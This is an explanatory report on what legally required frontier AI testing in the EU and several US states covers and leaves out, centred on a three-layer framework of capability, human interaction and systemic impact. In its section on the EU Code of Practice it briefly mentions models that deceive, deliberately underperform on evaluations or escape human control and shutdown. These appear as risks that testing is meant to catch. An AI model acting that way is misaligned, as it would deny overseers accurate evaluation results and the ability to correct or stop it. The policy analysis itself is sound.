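# What legally required frontier AI testing leaves out: human interaction and effects on society

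## What a model evaluation is, and how a law can require one

A model evaluation is a planned measurement of what an artificial intelligence (AI) model or product does, or of its effects on people and institutions. Companies that build AI models have run such tests for years, partly to find faults and compare versions. More recently, the European Union and several US states, including California, New York and Illinois, have passed laws requiring developers of the most capable models to test them for certain large-scale dangers, or to publish a testing plan and follow it. Some of these duties already apply, and others start in 2027 or 2028. Researchers in AI ethics and measurement object that this testing mostly examines what a model can do, and covers little of what happens when people use it or when it spreads through society.

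### Models, products and deployment

An AI model is built around a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts during training until the model turns inputs such as questions or images into useful outputs. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models. Lawmakers identify frontier models by the computing power used to train them. California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) (AGORA is an online archive of AI laws), sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ operations, or single arithmetic steps, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same figure. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, EU law presumes that a model is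 among the most advanced if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Only a handful of models have passed the American threshold so far, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, though analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

Computing power is a practical criterion because a developer can estimate it before training begins and so knows early whether the law will apply. But it does not reflect how many people use a model, or for what. A small model behind a companionship app that millions of teenagers use every night may fall below the threshold, while a very large model with a few dozen industrial customers falls above it. The three US states reserve their heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but a company's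 revenue is also a poor guide to who uses a given model.

Most people use AI models only through products, such as a chat application, a coding assistant or the help window on a bank's website. The product's maker gives the model an interface and standing instructions, may connect it to a search engine or company records, and decides who may open an account. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, places an "AI system" between the model and the product. The system is the model together with any fine-tuning and the filters that screen its inputs and outputs, ready to be built into a product. The distinction matters for testing because one model can be used in hundreds of products, and each added part can change what reaches the user. A test of the bare model may find a danger that a filter would have stopped,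 or miss one that arises only when a product gives the model a memory of past conversations or a flirtatious persona.

Under the three state laws, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Selling access to business customers therefore counts as deployment, as does a public launch. Giving the model to an outsider mainly for evaluation does not count, which leaves room for pre-deployment testing, meaning evaluation completed before users or customers receive the model. A company that runs a new model only among its own staff has not deployed it either, but the states separately require regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. EU law uses a similar concept, "placing on the market", which means first making a model available on the EU market. Both definitions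 refer to a single moment, whereas use builds up over months as people find purposes for a model that its developer never planned.

### Kinds of test

Weidinger and colleagues define evaluation broadly as measuring an AI system's performance or impact. Some evaluation is exploratory, meaning that a tester probes the system without a fixed script and notes what they find. In directed evaluation, the tester first picks a target, such as the risk that a model spreads false claims, and turns it into something countable, such as the share of 500 questions that the model answers falsely. The tester then measures this and compares the result with a standard of what is good, fair or safe enough. The choices of target, measure and standard all involve value judgements, so two testers can reach different verdicts on the same model without either making an error.

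Other writers use "evaluation" more narrowly. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) starts from a definition of evaluations as empirical tests that give early warning when a model approaches a dangerous capability. Under that definition, observing how people use a chatbot would not count as evaluation, and a law that requires only tests for dangerous capabilities would seem complete.

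El Filali and Bedar also separate evaluation from risk assessment. A risk assessment identifies harms that could occur and estimates their severity and likelihood. An evaluation uses experiments to determine whether failures do occur, how often, and under which conditions. The statutes use both terms, and the difference is easy to overlook. A developer could in principle complete much of a risk assessment by argument, with fairly little experimental evidence.

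Four kinds of test come up again and again:

- A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, for instance, is a multiple-choice exam that a program can mark automatically; where the answers are free text, people or a second AI model often do the marking, and the second model brings its own biases to the job.
- Red teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a model produce harmful or prohibited behaviour. EU law uses the term adversarial testing.
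- An uplift study is an experiment with people. One group attempts a task with the model's help and another without it, and the researchers compare how well the two groups do.
- In a user study, researchers observe or question people who use a product, often to learn where they get confused and what they come to rely on it for.

Benchmarks and most red teaming don't need ordinary users. A developer can run them quickly, repeat them on each new version and finish before the release date. Studies with people take time, require recruiting participants and often need an ethics board's approval, which probably partly explains why developers do fewer of them. But the two kinds of testing overlap. Weidinger and colleagues observe that red teaming can also yield evidence about people if the testers record how hard it is for a person to get the model to misbehave.

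### When the user is part of what is tested

A sociotechnical study treats a technology and the people and institutions that use it as a single object of study. An invented example shows why this is useful. A tenant wants to leave her flat and asks a chatbot how much notice she must give. The model correctly answers that, where she lives, a tenant on a rolling monthly tenancy must give one month. But she has a fixed-term lease with eight months left, which she didn't mention because she didn't know it mattered. Now suppose she does have a rolling tenancy, and the model correctly adds that the month runs from the next rent day. She skims the reply, counts from today, and ends up owing rent on a flat she has left.

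Neither mistake would lower the model's score on a benchmark of housing law, because the questions include the relevant facts and nobody has to act on the answers. A better model might well help by asking what kind of lease she has. But a researcher would have to study tenants to learn whether that question would bring out the missing fact and whether she would read the reply to the end. If a million tenants relied on the same chatbot, landlords, advice centres and courts would have to deal with the results, and measuring those effects would take another method. Weidinger and colleagues propose a framework with three layers, for the model, its users and society. They say capability tests are critical but cannot establish on their own whether a system is safe, because the harm a capability does depends on who uses it, for what purpose and in what circumstances.

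### Three legal techniques

"Mandatory testing" can mean any of three techniques that legislatures have used or considered, and they place quite different demands on a developer.

A law can directly require developers to evaluate their models. Article 55 of the EU AI Act, in force since August 2025, obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to "perform model evaluation" with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and to conduct and document adversarial testing. Such a provider breaks the law if it runs no tests, even if its own policy doesn't require any. Providers may show that they comply by relying on a code of practice or by offering the European Commission an adequate alternative.

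California requires large developers to publish and follow their own testing plans. Under the text in AGORA, each must write a "frontier AI framework" that describes, among other things, how it sets and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. When it deploys a new model, it must also publish summaries of the assessments it made under that framework and of their results. The statute names no particular test, so the developer is bound largely by what it wrote itself. The New York State Legislature took the same approach, and the attorney general there can seek up to $1 million for a first violation when a large developer fails to comply with its own framework. These laws give outsiders a published plan to hold a company to. But a vague plan is hard to violate, so a developer that promises demanding tests takes on more legal risk than one that promises very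 little.

The remaining technique is to require developers to submit to outside audits or government testing. Illinois will require large developers to retain an independent auditor every year from 2028. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes this as the only third-party audit requirement in any US AI law, and reports that a federal discussion draft would have the government license private organisations to perform such audits. An earlier California bill, SB 1047 of 2024, would have required third-party audits of developers' risk assessments and safeguards, according to a State Assembly committee analysis, but it did not become law.

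Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), another law firm's briefing, fairly presents the audit as a step from transparency to verification. The Act calls for a report on whether the developer has substantially complied with the section on frameworks and disclosure, where it departed from the requirements, and how well its internal controls work. The auditor has a right to see unredacted documents, but the audit section does not require the auditor to test the model. Government testing would go further, because public officials would have access to the model and would choose and run the tests themselves.

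### Why the laws leave the tests open

None of these laws specifies a benchmark or sets a pass mark. El Filali and Bedar find that the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US federal agency, similarly calls for documented test sets and metrics but does not prescribe how much testing is sufficient. They attribute this to the work being highly technical, fast-changing and closely dependent on how each system is built, so that a detailed rule would soon be out of date. For example, MMLU was once a standard measure of professional knowledge, but by their account frontier models have now effectively solved it. If a legislature had written it into a statute a few years ago, developers would today be running a test that could hardly distinguish one frontier model from another. Even when a law specifies a test, small changes in set-up, such as the format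 of the prompt or even its spacing, can shift a score considerably.

Another reason is uncertainty about the dangers themselves. The California State Assembly analysis quotes a warning that measures based on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared. A law that makes developers describe and disclose their own testing lets legislators act before anyone has settled which tests work. California's legislators could also build on existing practice, since they found that the major developers had already published frameworks voluntarily, though not all reported consistently.

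This openness leaves companies to define an adequate test, as El Filali and Bedar point out, at a time when specialists still dispute the methods. The laws are much less open about which harms count. The framework duties in the US states concern catastrophic risk, a term that limits them to very large harms. The EU duty concerns systemic risk, its legal term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Developers choose their own tests for dangers that a legislature has already selected, and they have a strong reason to prefer tests that they can finish before release. The tenant and her lease fall outside the American definition, and it is far from clear that they fall within the European one. How much that matters depends on which harms the required tests can detect.

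## The three layers of evaluation

In October 2023, Weidinger and colleagues published a framework that sorts evaluations by what the evaluator studies: an AI system on its own, the people who use it, or the society and environment around them. Readers can use the framework to work out which harms a given test could detect and which it would miss, however well the model scored.

The idea comes from safety engineering. Industries that handled hazardous materials in confined settings used to examine each component or step separately, list the ways it could fail, and treat the combined results as a safety evaluation of the whole system. Weidinger and colleagues follow the engineer Nancy Leveson in arguing that this method no longer works where people and software interact with great freedom, because their interaction can cause harm even if no part has failed. They want AI evaluators to move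 from assessing components to assessing whole systems, as safety engineers did.

### What evaluators study at each layer

At the capability layer, evaluators examine a system and its technical parts in isolation from real users. Most look at outputs, for instance to see whether a model repeats stereotypes, gets facts wrong or performs worse in some languages than in others. This layer also covers training data and safety filters. Filters are worth testing separately because one meant to block toxic language can remove a disproportionate amount of content from some groups.

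Besides benchmarks and adversarial testing, evaluators at this layer use human annotation, in which people judge a model's outputs against written criteria. Evaluators are still studying the outputs rather than the people judging them. Annotators' judgments are also imperfect, because developers seldom recruit annotators who represent the wider population, crowdsourcing platforms give annotators a financial reason to hurry, and some annotators now use AI systems to help with the work.

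The human-interaction layer concerns the people who use a system or come across its outputs. Evaluators examine whether the system does its job at the point of use, for whom it works well, and what side effects it has. This always requires human participants. In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues judged that using models to simulate participants was too immature to support decisions about releasing a system. They also count annotators among the people to study, because the job can expose them to violent or abusive material.

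Researchers can run behavioural experiments, which isolate one mechanism under controlled conditions, for example to test whether human-like cues make people trust a system too much. An experiment with few participants may miss a small effect, and its result may not carry over to ordinary life. Researchers can also do user research on a particular product, with interviews, surveys or sessions in which people think aloud as they work, but the findings often don't extend to other products. A third method is to monitor how people use a product already on the market. Monitoring rarely establishes what caused a change, but it can pick up effects that outlast the session. For example, researchers who studied a platform where people learned the board game Go from an AI teacher found changes in the players' skill and style afterwards.

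The systemic-impact layer covers effects on institutions, economies, public life and the natural environment. The "system" may be a national labour market or a single hospital. Some effects are too small to notice in any one user. Others, such as a growing sameness in what people write and create, appear only when very many people rely on the same few models.

Evaluators can run a pilot or staged release, in which an institution adopts a tool under close observation. They can also do impact assessments before or after deployment, forecast effects, or run simulations. Pilots can mislead because widespread adoption may cancel an effect that a small trial found. An assessment made after deployment comes too late to prevent the harm it measures. A labour-market forecast that compares a model's abilities with the tasks in a job can show which jobs are exposed, but predicting whether the workers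 will become more productive or lose their jobs requires further assumptions.

Weidinger and colleagues say evaluators can work on all three layers at once, even though the layers roughly follow the course of development, from laboratory tests to user tests to social research after launch. Before a model is finished, its developer can inspect the training data, a psychologist can study how people come to rely on automated advice, and an economist can measure what a comparable earlier technology did to wages. The layers are not ranked. Influence between the layers also runs back towards the model, since annotators' opinions shape the data that developers use to adapt it.

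It would be unfair to fault a law on pre-deployment testing for leaving out users and society if evaluators could study them only after release. The argument against a fixed sequence is convincing for human interaction, because a developer can recruit participants before launch. It is weaker for systemic impact. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can anticipate societal harms before release but can measure them only once people have adopted the system. Before release, a law could therefore demand mostly forecasts, pilots and comparisons.

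### Misinformation at all three layers

Weidinger and colleagues illustrate the framework by applying every layer to one risk, misinformation. Nobody can observe "misinformation harm" directly, so they first break it into narrower concepts and then look for something to measure for each.

Weidinger and colleagues begin with factuality at the capability layer. An evaluator can check a model's statements against Wikipedia or a database of facts, or run TruthfulQA, a benchmark that measures how often a model gives false answers learned from human writing. Such tests go out of date as knowledge changes, and they are hard to build where people dispute what is true. The evaluator also needs to measure credibility, because a false output may not mislead anyone. Few viewers will believe a generated video of a cat scuba diving, for example. Automatic scores can rate how closely a generated image resembles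 real ones, though critics have found that these scores match human perception poorly. Finally, Weidinger and colleagues consider societal relevance, because a fabricated video of police violence may do more damage just before an election than at another time. They have no ready metric for this and suggest that fact-checkers and journalists draw up criteria.

Evaluations at the human-interaction layer study deception and persuasion. Researchers show participants a mix of real and synthetic material and record which items they think are real, or they measure participants' opinions before and after they talk with a model. They also need to test whether people stop believing true things. Labels on synthetic content may not help as intended, since earlier research suggests that they can make unlabelled content seem more accurate than it is.

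At the systemic-impact layer, evaluators can track public trust in the media or estimate how much false synthetic material is circulating. They can also look for damage to shared sources of knowledge. For example, researchers compared activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, between places with different levels of access to a generative AI system.

Results from the three layers can conflict. A model that rarely makes mistakes could mislead many people if they have stopped checking its answers, while a less accurate one might mislead few if the product displays its sources prominently. Evaluators could not distinguish these cases using a factuality score.

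The worked example separates the layers less cleanly than the framework's diagram of three nested circles. Under the capability layer, Weidinger and colleagues mention a benchmark of how well people tell real images from generated ones, though they note that it targets an outcome of the next layer. They place tests of watermarks (hidden signals that identify synthetic content) under systemic impact, although an engineer could run many such tests on a folder of files.

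### Cases near the boundaries

Red teaming can belong to either the capability layer or the human interaction layer. Whether the model ever produced instructions for a weapon is a finding about capability. The hours, attempts and tricks it took measure what Weidinger and colleagues call friction, which belongs to human interaction. But professional testers aren't typical misusers, so their effort is at best a rough guide to how hard it would be for an amateur or a determined criminal to get the same instructions.

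Uplift studies are harder to place because Weidinger and colleagues do not discuss them by name. Their nearest example is dangerous biological information. At the capability layer, the evaluator tests whether the model can produce it. At the human-interaction layer, the evaluator estimates how likely people are to follow hazardous instructions by accident when using the model as a laboratory assistant, or how much difficulty someone who wants to cause harm would face. At the systemic-impact layer, the evaluator models how a new biological hazard might spread. An uplift study belongs at the human-interaction layer under this scheme because it has human participants and measures the joint performance of person and model.

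A study with human participants is often meant to find out whether a model has a dangerous capability. The participants stand in for a future attacker, and the researchers have little interest in how the experience affects them. The layer of an evaluation therefore doesn't determine which harm it addresses. A law could require studies with hundreds of people and still leave out emotional dependence, bad advice and every other harm to ordinary users, if the studies only had to test whether the model helps someone build a weapon.

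Energy use per query is a capability measure, because an engineer can obtain it without any real users. Estimating environmental damage also requires the number of queries, the source of the electricity, the water that the data centre draws for cooling and the condition of the local ecosystem. Two models with the same energy use per query can therefore do very different amounts of harm. A developer that reports this figure provides useful information but has not assessed its environmental impact. Weidinger and colleagues treat the figure as an early proxy, which systemic evaluation should then calibrate.

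### How many evaluations address each layer

To find out how much work existed at each layer, Weidinger and colleagues and their reviewers gathered all the relevant evaluations they knew of up to 10 October 2023. An entry had to consist either of a set of inputs with a metric or of the application of a method, such as a red-teaming exercise or a user study. A publication also had to report results from applying it to a generative AI system. The team coded each entry by the type of output it tested, the area of risk and the layer. A chart in the accompanying blog post by Weidinger and Isaac (2023), *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, gives the split:

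- capability layer: 85.6%
- human-interaction layer: 9.1%
- systemic-impact layer: 5.3%

Weidinger and colleagues warn that their collection is probably incomplete, covers a single point in time, and codes outputs but not inputs. The percentages also count evaluations rather than effort, so a benchmark that runs in an afternoon has the same weight as a year of observation in a hospital. Companies test their products with users, mostly to improve them, but don't commonly publish the results, so they may know more about human interaction than the count reflects. The collection also excluded methods that nobody had yet applied to generative AI, which probably left out much social research on earlier technologies. Even so, capability evaluations outnumbered the rest by about six to one, so it would take many missing studies to reverse that.

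The same group soon repeated the exercise with a more systematic search. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) drew on academic databases, policy organisations' websites, developers' technical documents, cit"trails" from known papers and submissions through an online form. It found more than 200 evaluations published between January 2018 and 15 December 2023. Again, most of them examined a model's outputs in isolation. Studies of users or society were more common for socioeconomic and environmental harms and for threats to human autonomy. The search covered only publications in English, and the team did not check the quality of the evaluations it included. The second review strengthens the first but does not independently confirm it, because all thirteen people who wrote the earlier paper also worked on this one, it uses the same definition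 of the layers, and the period it covers ends only two months later.

Rauh and colleagues offer some explanations for the imbalance. AI practitioners know benchmarks well and favour them. Developers publish many evaluations, mostly of capabilities, when they announce a new model. Outside researchers can usually send questions to a commercial model but cannot inspect its training data or filters, so they too test outputs. Rauh and colleagues think evaluators therefore measure mainly what someone has already anticipated, and lack a sound basis for deciding what counts as good performance in real use.

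In a newer and larger count, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued with model releases and 248 later sources, most of them by third parties. They looked for seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. They scored each report from 0, for no evaluation, to 3, for enough detail that a reader could understand and interpret the result.

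On average, developers' own reports scored 0.77 and third-party evaluations scored 2.64. Only about 8% of the developers' reports covered labour conditions. The average score for reporting on environmental impact fell from 2.25 for the four models in the sample released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven released in the third quarter of 2025. Reuel and colleagues also describe a decline in reporting on bias, but those quarterly averages fluctuate, and the latest, 1.09, was well above the previous quarter's 0.32. The scores measure how fully a developer reported its tests, so a detailed account of a poor test could score 3.

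This evidence doesn't show whether the imbalance between the layers persists. Reuel and colleagues deliberately considered only properties that a developer can assess without knowing where or by whom the model will be used, which excluded effects on people and society. The percentages by layer therefore describe 2023 and may not describe testing in 2026. The newer count does show that many developers report little even on social topics they could study without users, so their release reports are unlikely to have become thorough on topics that are harder to study. However, the count excluded joint evaluations with outside bodies on dangers in areas such as biosecurity, where developers may well do more.

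Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that develop models. One company interviewee said that evaluations often run only if they help a product's adoption, affect business metrics, "or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies report nothing on the environment because the subject has become touchy and they don't want to look bad. Ten interviews are too few to establish how common these motives are, but the fall in environmental reporting is consistent with them, since developers had shown a few years earlier that they could provide the figures.

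### Other ways of dividing the field

A 2023 taxonomy by Solaiman and colleagues, on which Reuel and colleagues built their count, has only two levels. Evaluations of the base system cover properties that do not depend on deployment. Evaluations of people and society cover all the effects of deployment, including those on trust, inequality, the concentration of authority and jobs. The two levels depend on each other. A test of the model may reveal a biased association, but only a study of its use can link that bias to discrimination against people.

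Solaiman and colleagues also draw the line in a different place. They assign the labour of data workers to the base system, because it is part of how a developer makes the model, whereas Weidinger and colleagues study harm to annotators at the human-interaction layer. Two levels are easier to apply and avoid arguments over how to separate effects on users from effects on society. Three layers are more useful for judging a testing law, though, because they separate a study of 200 volunteers, which a developer could finish before release, from a change in public trust, which may take years to show.

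*Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap* (Liao and Xiao, 2023) draws on research into how people use computers. It takes the term "socio-technical gap" from Mark Ackerman, who argued in 2000 that technology will always fall short of what people need in a particular setting, because human activity is flexible and nuanced while computation is rigid. Liao and Xiao say the gap matters more now that a few general-purpose models power a wide range of applications. They argue that an evaluation should estimate how far a model meets people's needs in a given use, and that the evaluation's designers should be open about which needs it leaves out.

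They judge evaluations by two kinds of realism. Context realism is how closely the task resembles the situation in which people will use the model, and human requirement realism is how well the measure reflects what those people need from it. More of either usually costs more. They draw on a scale from research on explainable AI, which tries to make a model's decisions understandable. In the most expensive tests, people do real tasks with the finished application. In cheaper tests, people do a simplified task, such as rating the quality of an explanation. The cheapest tests use a formula and no people.

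This scale is separate from the three layers, and a more realistic evaluation doesn't always belong to a higher layer. A benchmark of housing questions copied from tenants' own muddled messages would be more realistic than one written by lawyers, but it would still be a capability test. An experiment in which students pretend to be tenants would count as human-interaction evaluation but might be unrealistic. If a law simply required "user studies", developers could comply with cheap ones that reveal little. Liao and Xiao are also as concerned with usefulness as with harm, so they consider failures that no list of dangers would include.

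In a 2019 work on fairness in machine learning, Selbst and colleagues called the error of drawing a system's boundary too tightly the "framing trap". An engineer checking whether an algorithm is fair may consider only the data and the model, and leave out the judge or manager who acts on its output. Rauh and colleagues cite that work for the widely held assumption that evaluators can assess a system apart from its context. The framing trap is a warning rather than a way to classify tests, and it applies beyond the capability layer. Researchers studying users can make the same mistake if they ignore, say, the employer who sets the users' pace of work.

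### Objections to the framework

A fair criticism of the framework is that the boundaries between its layers are blurred. Weidinger and Isaac themselves call the layers "a matter of degree, rather than being neatly divided", so any count by layer depends partly on the coders' judgement. This has little effect on the main result, since capability evaluations would still make up 77% of the total if a tenth of those coded as capability belonged in other layers. The blurred boundaries would cause more trouble in a statute. A developer required to evaluate "human interaction" could submit notes on how long its red team took to break the model, and could find some support for this in the framework. Legislators would have to specify whom the developer must study and what it must measure.

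The framework also has no rule for weighing the layers against each other. Weidinger and colleagues say that combining results from every layer gives a comprehensive evaluation, but they do not explain what to conclude when a model does well in the laboratory and badly with users, or when users are satisfied but public trust is falling. The omission is partly deliberate, because they want legitimate bodies, such as democratic institutions or expert groups, to set the thresholds, which may differ between uses. That is reasonable for researchers at a company. Regulators can therefore use the framework to find gaps in a testing regime, but it does not help them decide whether a particular model should go on sale.

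General-purpose models are also hard to test in practice. If context determines harm, a developer can't know which contexts to test until it knows how people will use its model. Rauh and colleagues answer that the developer can write out likely uses step by step, starting with the riskiest, and evaluate the model in those. They add that this can't replace later evaluation of actual use. Their answer seems adequate for foreseeable uses such as medical advice or companionship, but it can't cover uses that nobody foresaw.

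Weidinger and colleagues all worked at Google DeepMind, a leading developer of frontier models, and their division of responsibility is convenient for such a company. They assign the main responsibility for capability evaluation to model developers, for human interaction to makers of applications, and for systemic impact to governments and other third parties. A company that only sells access to a model could cite this to justify testing only capabilities. However, they also say that all parties bear some responsibility at every layer, and that one company often builds both the model and the product. They also call for independent evaluators who keep some tests secret from developers, which is unlikely to serve a developer's commercial interest.

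A more serious problem for this division of labour is that companies hold evidence that other evaluators need. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that application developers may have proprietary data on how consumers use a system. Reuel and colleagues found that third parties did the more thorough work on bias and unequal performance, but could not reliably study labour practices, costs or environmental effects without information that only developers have. One of their interviewees said that some providers of computing power won't even reveal a data centre's postcode. Governments and universities can take on systemic evaluation only if companies give them this information, and under a voluntary framework companies are free to refuse.

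## What the EU requires developers to test

Besides evaluating its model, a provider covered by Article 55(1) of the EU AI Act must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

The duty to evaluate concerns the model, so a provider could largely fulfil it with capability tests. The duty to assess risks also covers risks from the model's use, and Article 55 prescribes no method for assessing them. A provider may therefore need evidence about people and institutions even if its laboratory tests involve neither. How much evidence it needs depends on what the Act means by systemic risk and on the Code of Practice, which most leading Western developers have signed to show that they comply with the Act.

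### Systemic risk in law

Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, meaning the companies that build on a model and their customers.

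Recital 110 gives examples of systemic risks, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes and economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. (A recital explains a law's purpose and helps courts interpret it, but creates no duties of its own.) The recital also refers to dangers already identified in international discussions, such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, as well as harmful bias, disinformation and damage to privacy.

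The legal term "systemic risk" determines which dangers a provider must deal with, while the similarly named systemic-impact layer describes what an evaluator studies. A model's ability to help someone build a biological weapon is a systemic risk in law, and an evaluator can test part of it with a set of questions and no users. The effect of a cheap tutoring model on how a country's schools teach writing belongs to the systemic-impact layer, but it is probably not a systemic risk in law, because a model well behind the frontier could have the same effect.

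Which risks qualify depends on how strictly one reads "specific". If a risk had to be absent from weaker models, almost nothing would qualify, since older models can already write phishing emails and persuasive essays. A looser reading would require only that frontier models materially increase the risk. Discrimination could then qualify if greater capability led employers and public agencies to hand more decisions to a model. The case of the tenant who misread her notice period would still be unlikely to qualify, because a much weaker model could have given her the same answer.

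### How the Code divides the work

The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, counts 40 measures across transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), independent experts appointed by the Commission, set out how a provider can meet Article 55. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, reproduces the text on its web page *Safety & Security Chapter*, with a statement by the chapter's chairs and vice-chairs. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter at the time as the clearest account yet of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models.

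Signing is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance, although the Code itself includes a warning that following it is not conclusive evidence. A developer that signs works through a series of steps, which fall at different layers:

| Step in the Code | What the developer must do | Layer | Evidence about people or society |
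|---|---|---|---|
| Measure 2.1, Appendix 1 | Identify systemic risks | All three | Must consider possible harms to rights and society, but need not study them |
| Measure 3.1 | Gather information not tied to one model | All three | Interviews, surveys and consultations are optional |
| Measure 3.2, Appendix 3 | Evaluate the model | Mostly capability | Permitted, for example through uplift studies |
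| Measures 3.3 and 3.4 | Model how harm could arise and estimate its probability and severity | Systemic impact | Must reach a conclusion, but need not measure effects |
| Measure 4.1 | Decide whether the risk is acceptable | Mostly capability | Must take into account whatever it has gathered |

### Choosing the risks

Four "specified systemic risks" apply to every signatory, whatever it thinks of their likelihood:

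- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks come from making attacks or accidents with such materials easier or more damaging.
- Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence covers help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- Harmful manipulation covers the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, on a large scale or among important decision-makers.

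To identify any other dangers, the developer must list candidates under five headings from the Act's definition of systemic risk: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on a set of examples that includes public mental health, non-discrimination, privacy, the environment, economic security, democratic processes and the concentration of power. It then examines the nature and sources of each candidate and decides which are systemic.

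A signatory must consider social harms, but it could consider emotional dependence on chatbots under public mental health, conclude that less capable models cause it as well, and do no further work on it. The later duties to gather information, run evaluations and set limits apply only to risks that the developer has identified. Appendix 1 also lists possible sources of risk, including the number of end-users, the vulnerability of the social environment and the use of a model for unsuitable purposes. These give a developer reasons to take widespread use seriously, but they don't require it to identify a risk that it considers unconnected to frontier capabilities.

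Officials can question such a decision. Before release, the developer normally has to give the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, a report describing how it identified the model's risks. The public may learn much less, because signatories publish only summaries, and only to the extent necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### What the evaluations must contain

Before testing, the developer gathers "model-independent information", which can inform the assessment of several models. The suggested methods range from web searches and literature reviews to expert panels, surveys and community consultations on how models affect people, including vulnerable groups. The search must be broad and deep enough for the risk, so a few hours of web searching would be hard to defend for a serious danger. Measure 3.1 does not require a developer to talk to anyone who uses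 its products. If a developer does, the findings must inform the design of its evaluations, so a consultation with teenagers or carers could lead to a test that engineers would not have thought of.

The evaluations must assess a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". Propensities are tendencies, such as a habit of deceiving, and affordances are what a model's set-up allows it to do, such as use a web browser. The glossary doesn't define "effects", but the word is broad enough to cover effects on users and society. However, the "and/or" means a developer can assess capabilities alone if that suits the risk and meets the required standard.

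The Code's examples of testing methods include question sets, benchmarks, red teaming, uplift studies, simulations and "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have an undesirable trait so that they can study it. Of these, only uplift studies directly measure how well people do something with a model. The list omits user studies and field trials, but it is not exhaustive, and developers may use them. Developers must also do some open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour, but they can use their own staff for this.

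Appendix 3 requires evaluations to have internal validity, so that the results are sound within the test setting, and reproducibility, so that others can obtain them again. It also requires external validity, which it defines narrowly. Results must be good enough to serve as a proxy for "model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". The model that told the tenant to count from the next rent day would behave the same way in a test as in her home, so the test would meet this definition even though she would still count from the wrong day.

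Evaluators must also try to draw out the model's full abilities and guard against it deliberately underperforming. They have to match the means of likely misusers and the context in which the developer expects people to use the model. The examples of context are technical: the tools a model can use and its scaffolding, the software that lets it plan and carry out longer tasks. This is better than testing the model alone because it brings the evaluation closer to the product. But a test could reproduce the product exactly and still not involve any of its users, who may be tired, in a hurry or fifteen years old.

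The Code suggests at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods. That could be enough for an experiment in which people have a single conversation with a model, if the researchers had prepared it in advance, but not for a study of how people are affected by talking to an AI companion every night for half a year. A developer may take longer, but this delays the launch.

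Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the developer can't find qualified ones or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. A model meets that standard only if it doesn't score materially higher than the earlier one on benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different risk scenario, and know of no difference in the model's tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk. A new version with the same scores but a more affectionate manner and ten times as many users would meet the benchmark condition. It ought to fail the other conditions, but whether it did would depend on how carefully the developer had checked them.

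### How test results affect a release

The developer must estimate the probability and severity of harm for each risk it has identified. This estimate is a claim about society, because severity depends on how many people the harm reaches and how well institutions cope with it. The developer can still base the estimate on test scores, written scenarios and expert judgement, and can express it as a range of probabilities and of harm in euros, or as a single word such as "moderate".

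Measure 4.1 then requires the developer to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. For the four specified risks, the developer must define the tiers by model capabilities and may add tendencies, risk estimates or other metrics. For other risks, it may use different criteria where tiers are unsuitable. The developer therefore has more freedom to set limits based on social outcomes for the risks that it could have left out.

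Basing tiers on capabilities is practical because a developer can measure capabilities before release. A limit such as "no fall in public trust" would take effect only after the damage. But a capability tier doesn't depend on how many people use the model, so a model that is below the tier with a thousand users is still below it with half a billion.

Evidence about people still has some effect at this stage. The developer must take into account all the information it gathered while identifying and analysing a risk, so it can't commission a survey and then ignore an unfavourable result. It must also include a safety margin that allows for the limitations of its assessment. A developer that knows little about how people respond to its model should therefore need a wider margin than one that has studied their responses.

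If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must take measures such as withholding, restricting or recalling the model, and assess it again before going ahead. A study of users can therefore block a release. But the developer usually decides whether to run the study, so a company that expects a bad result has a reason not to run one. The developer also always writes the criteria for judging the result.

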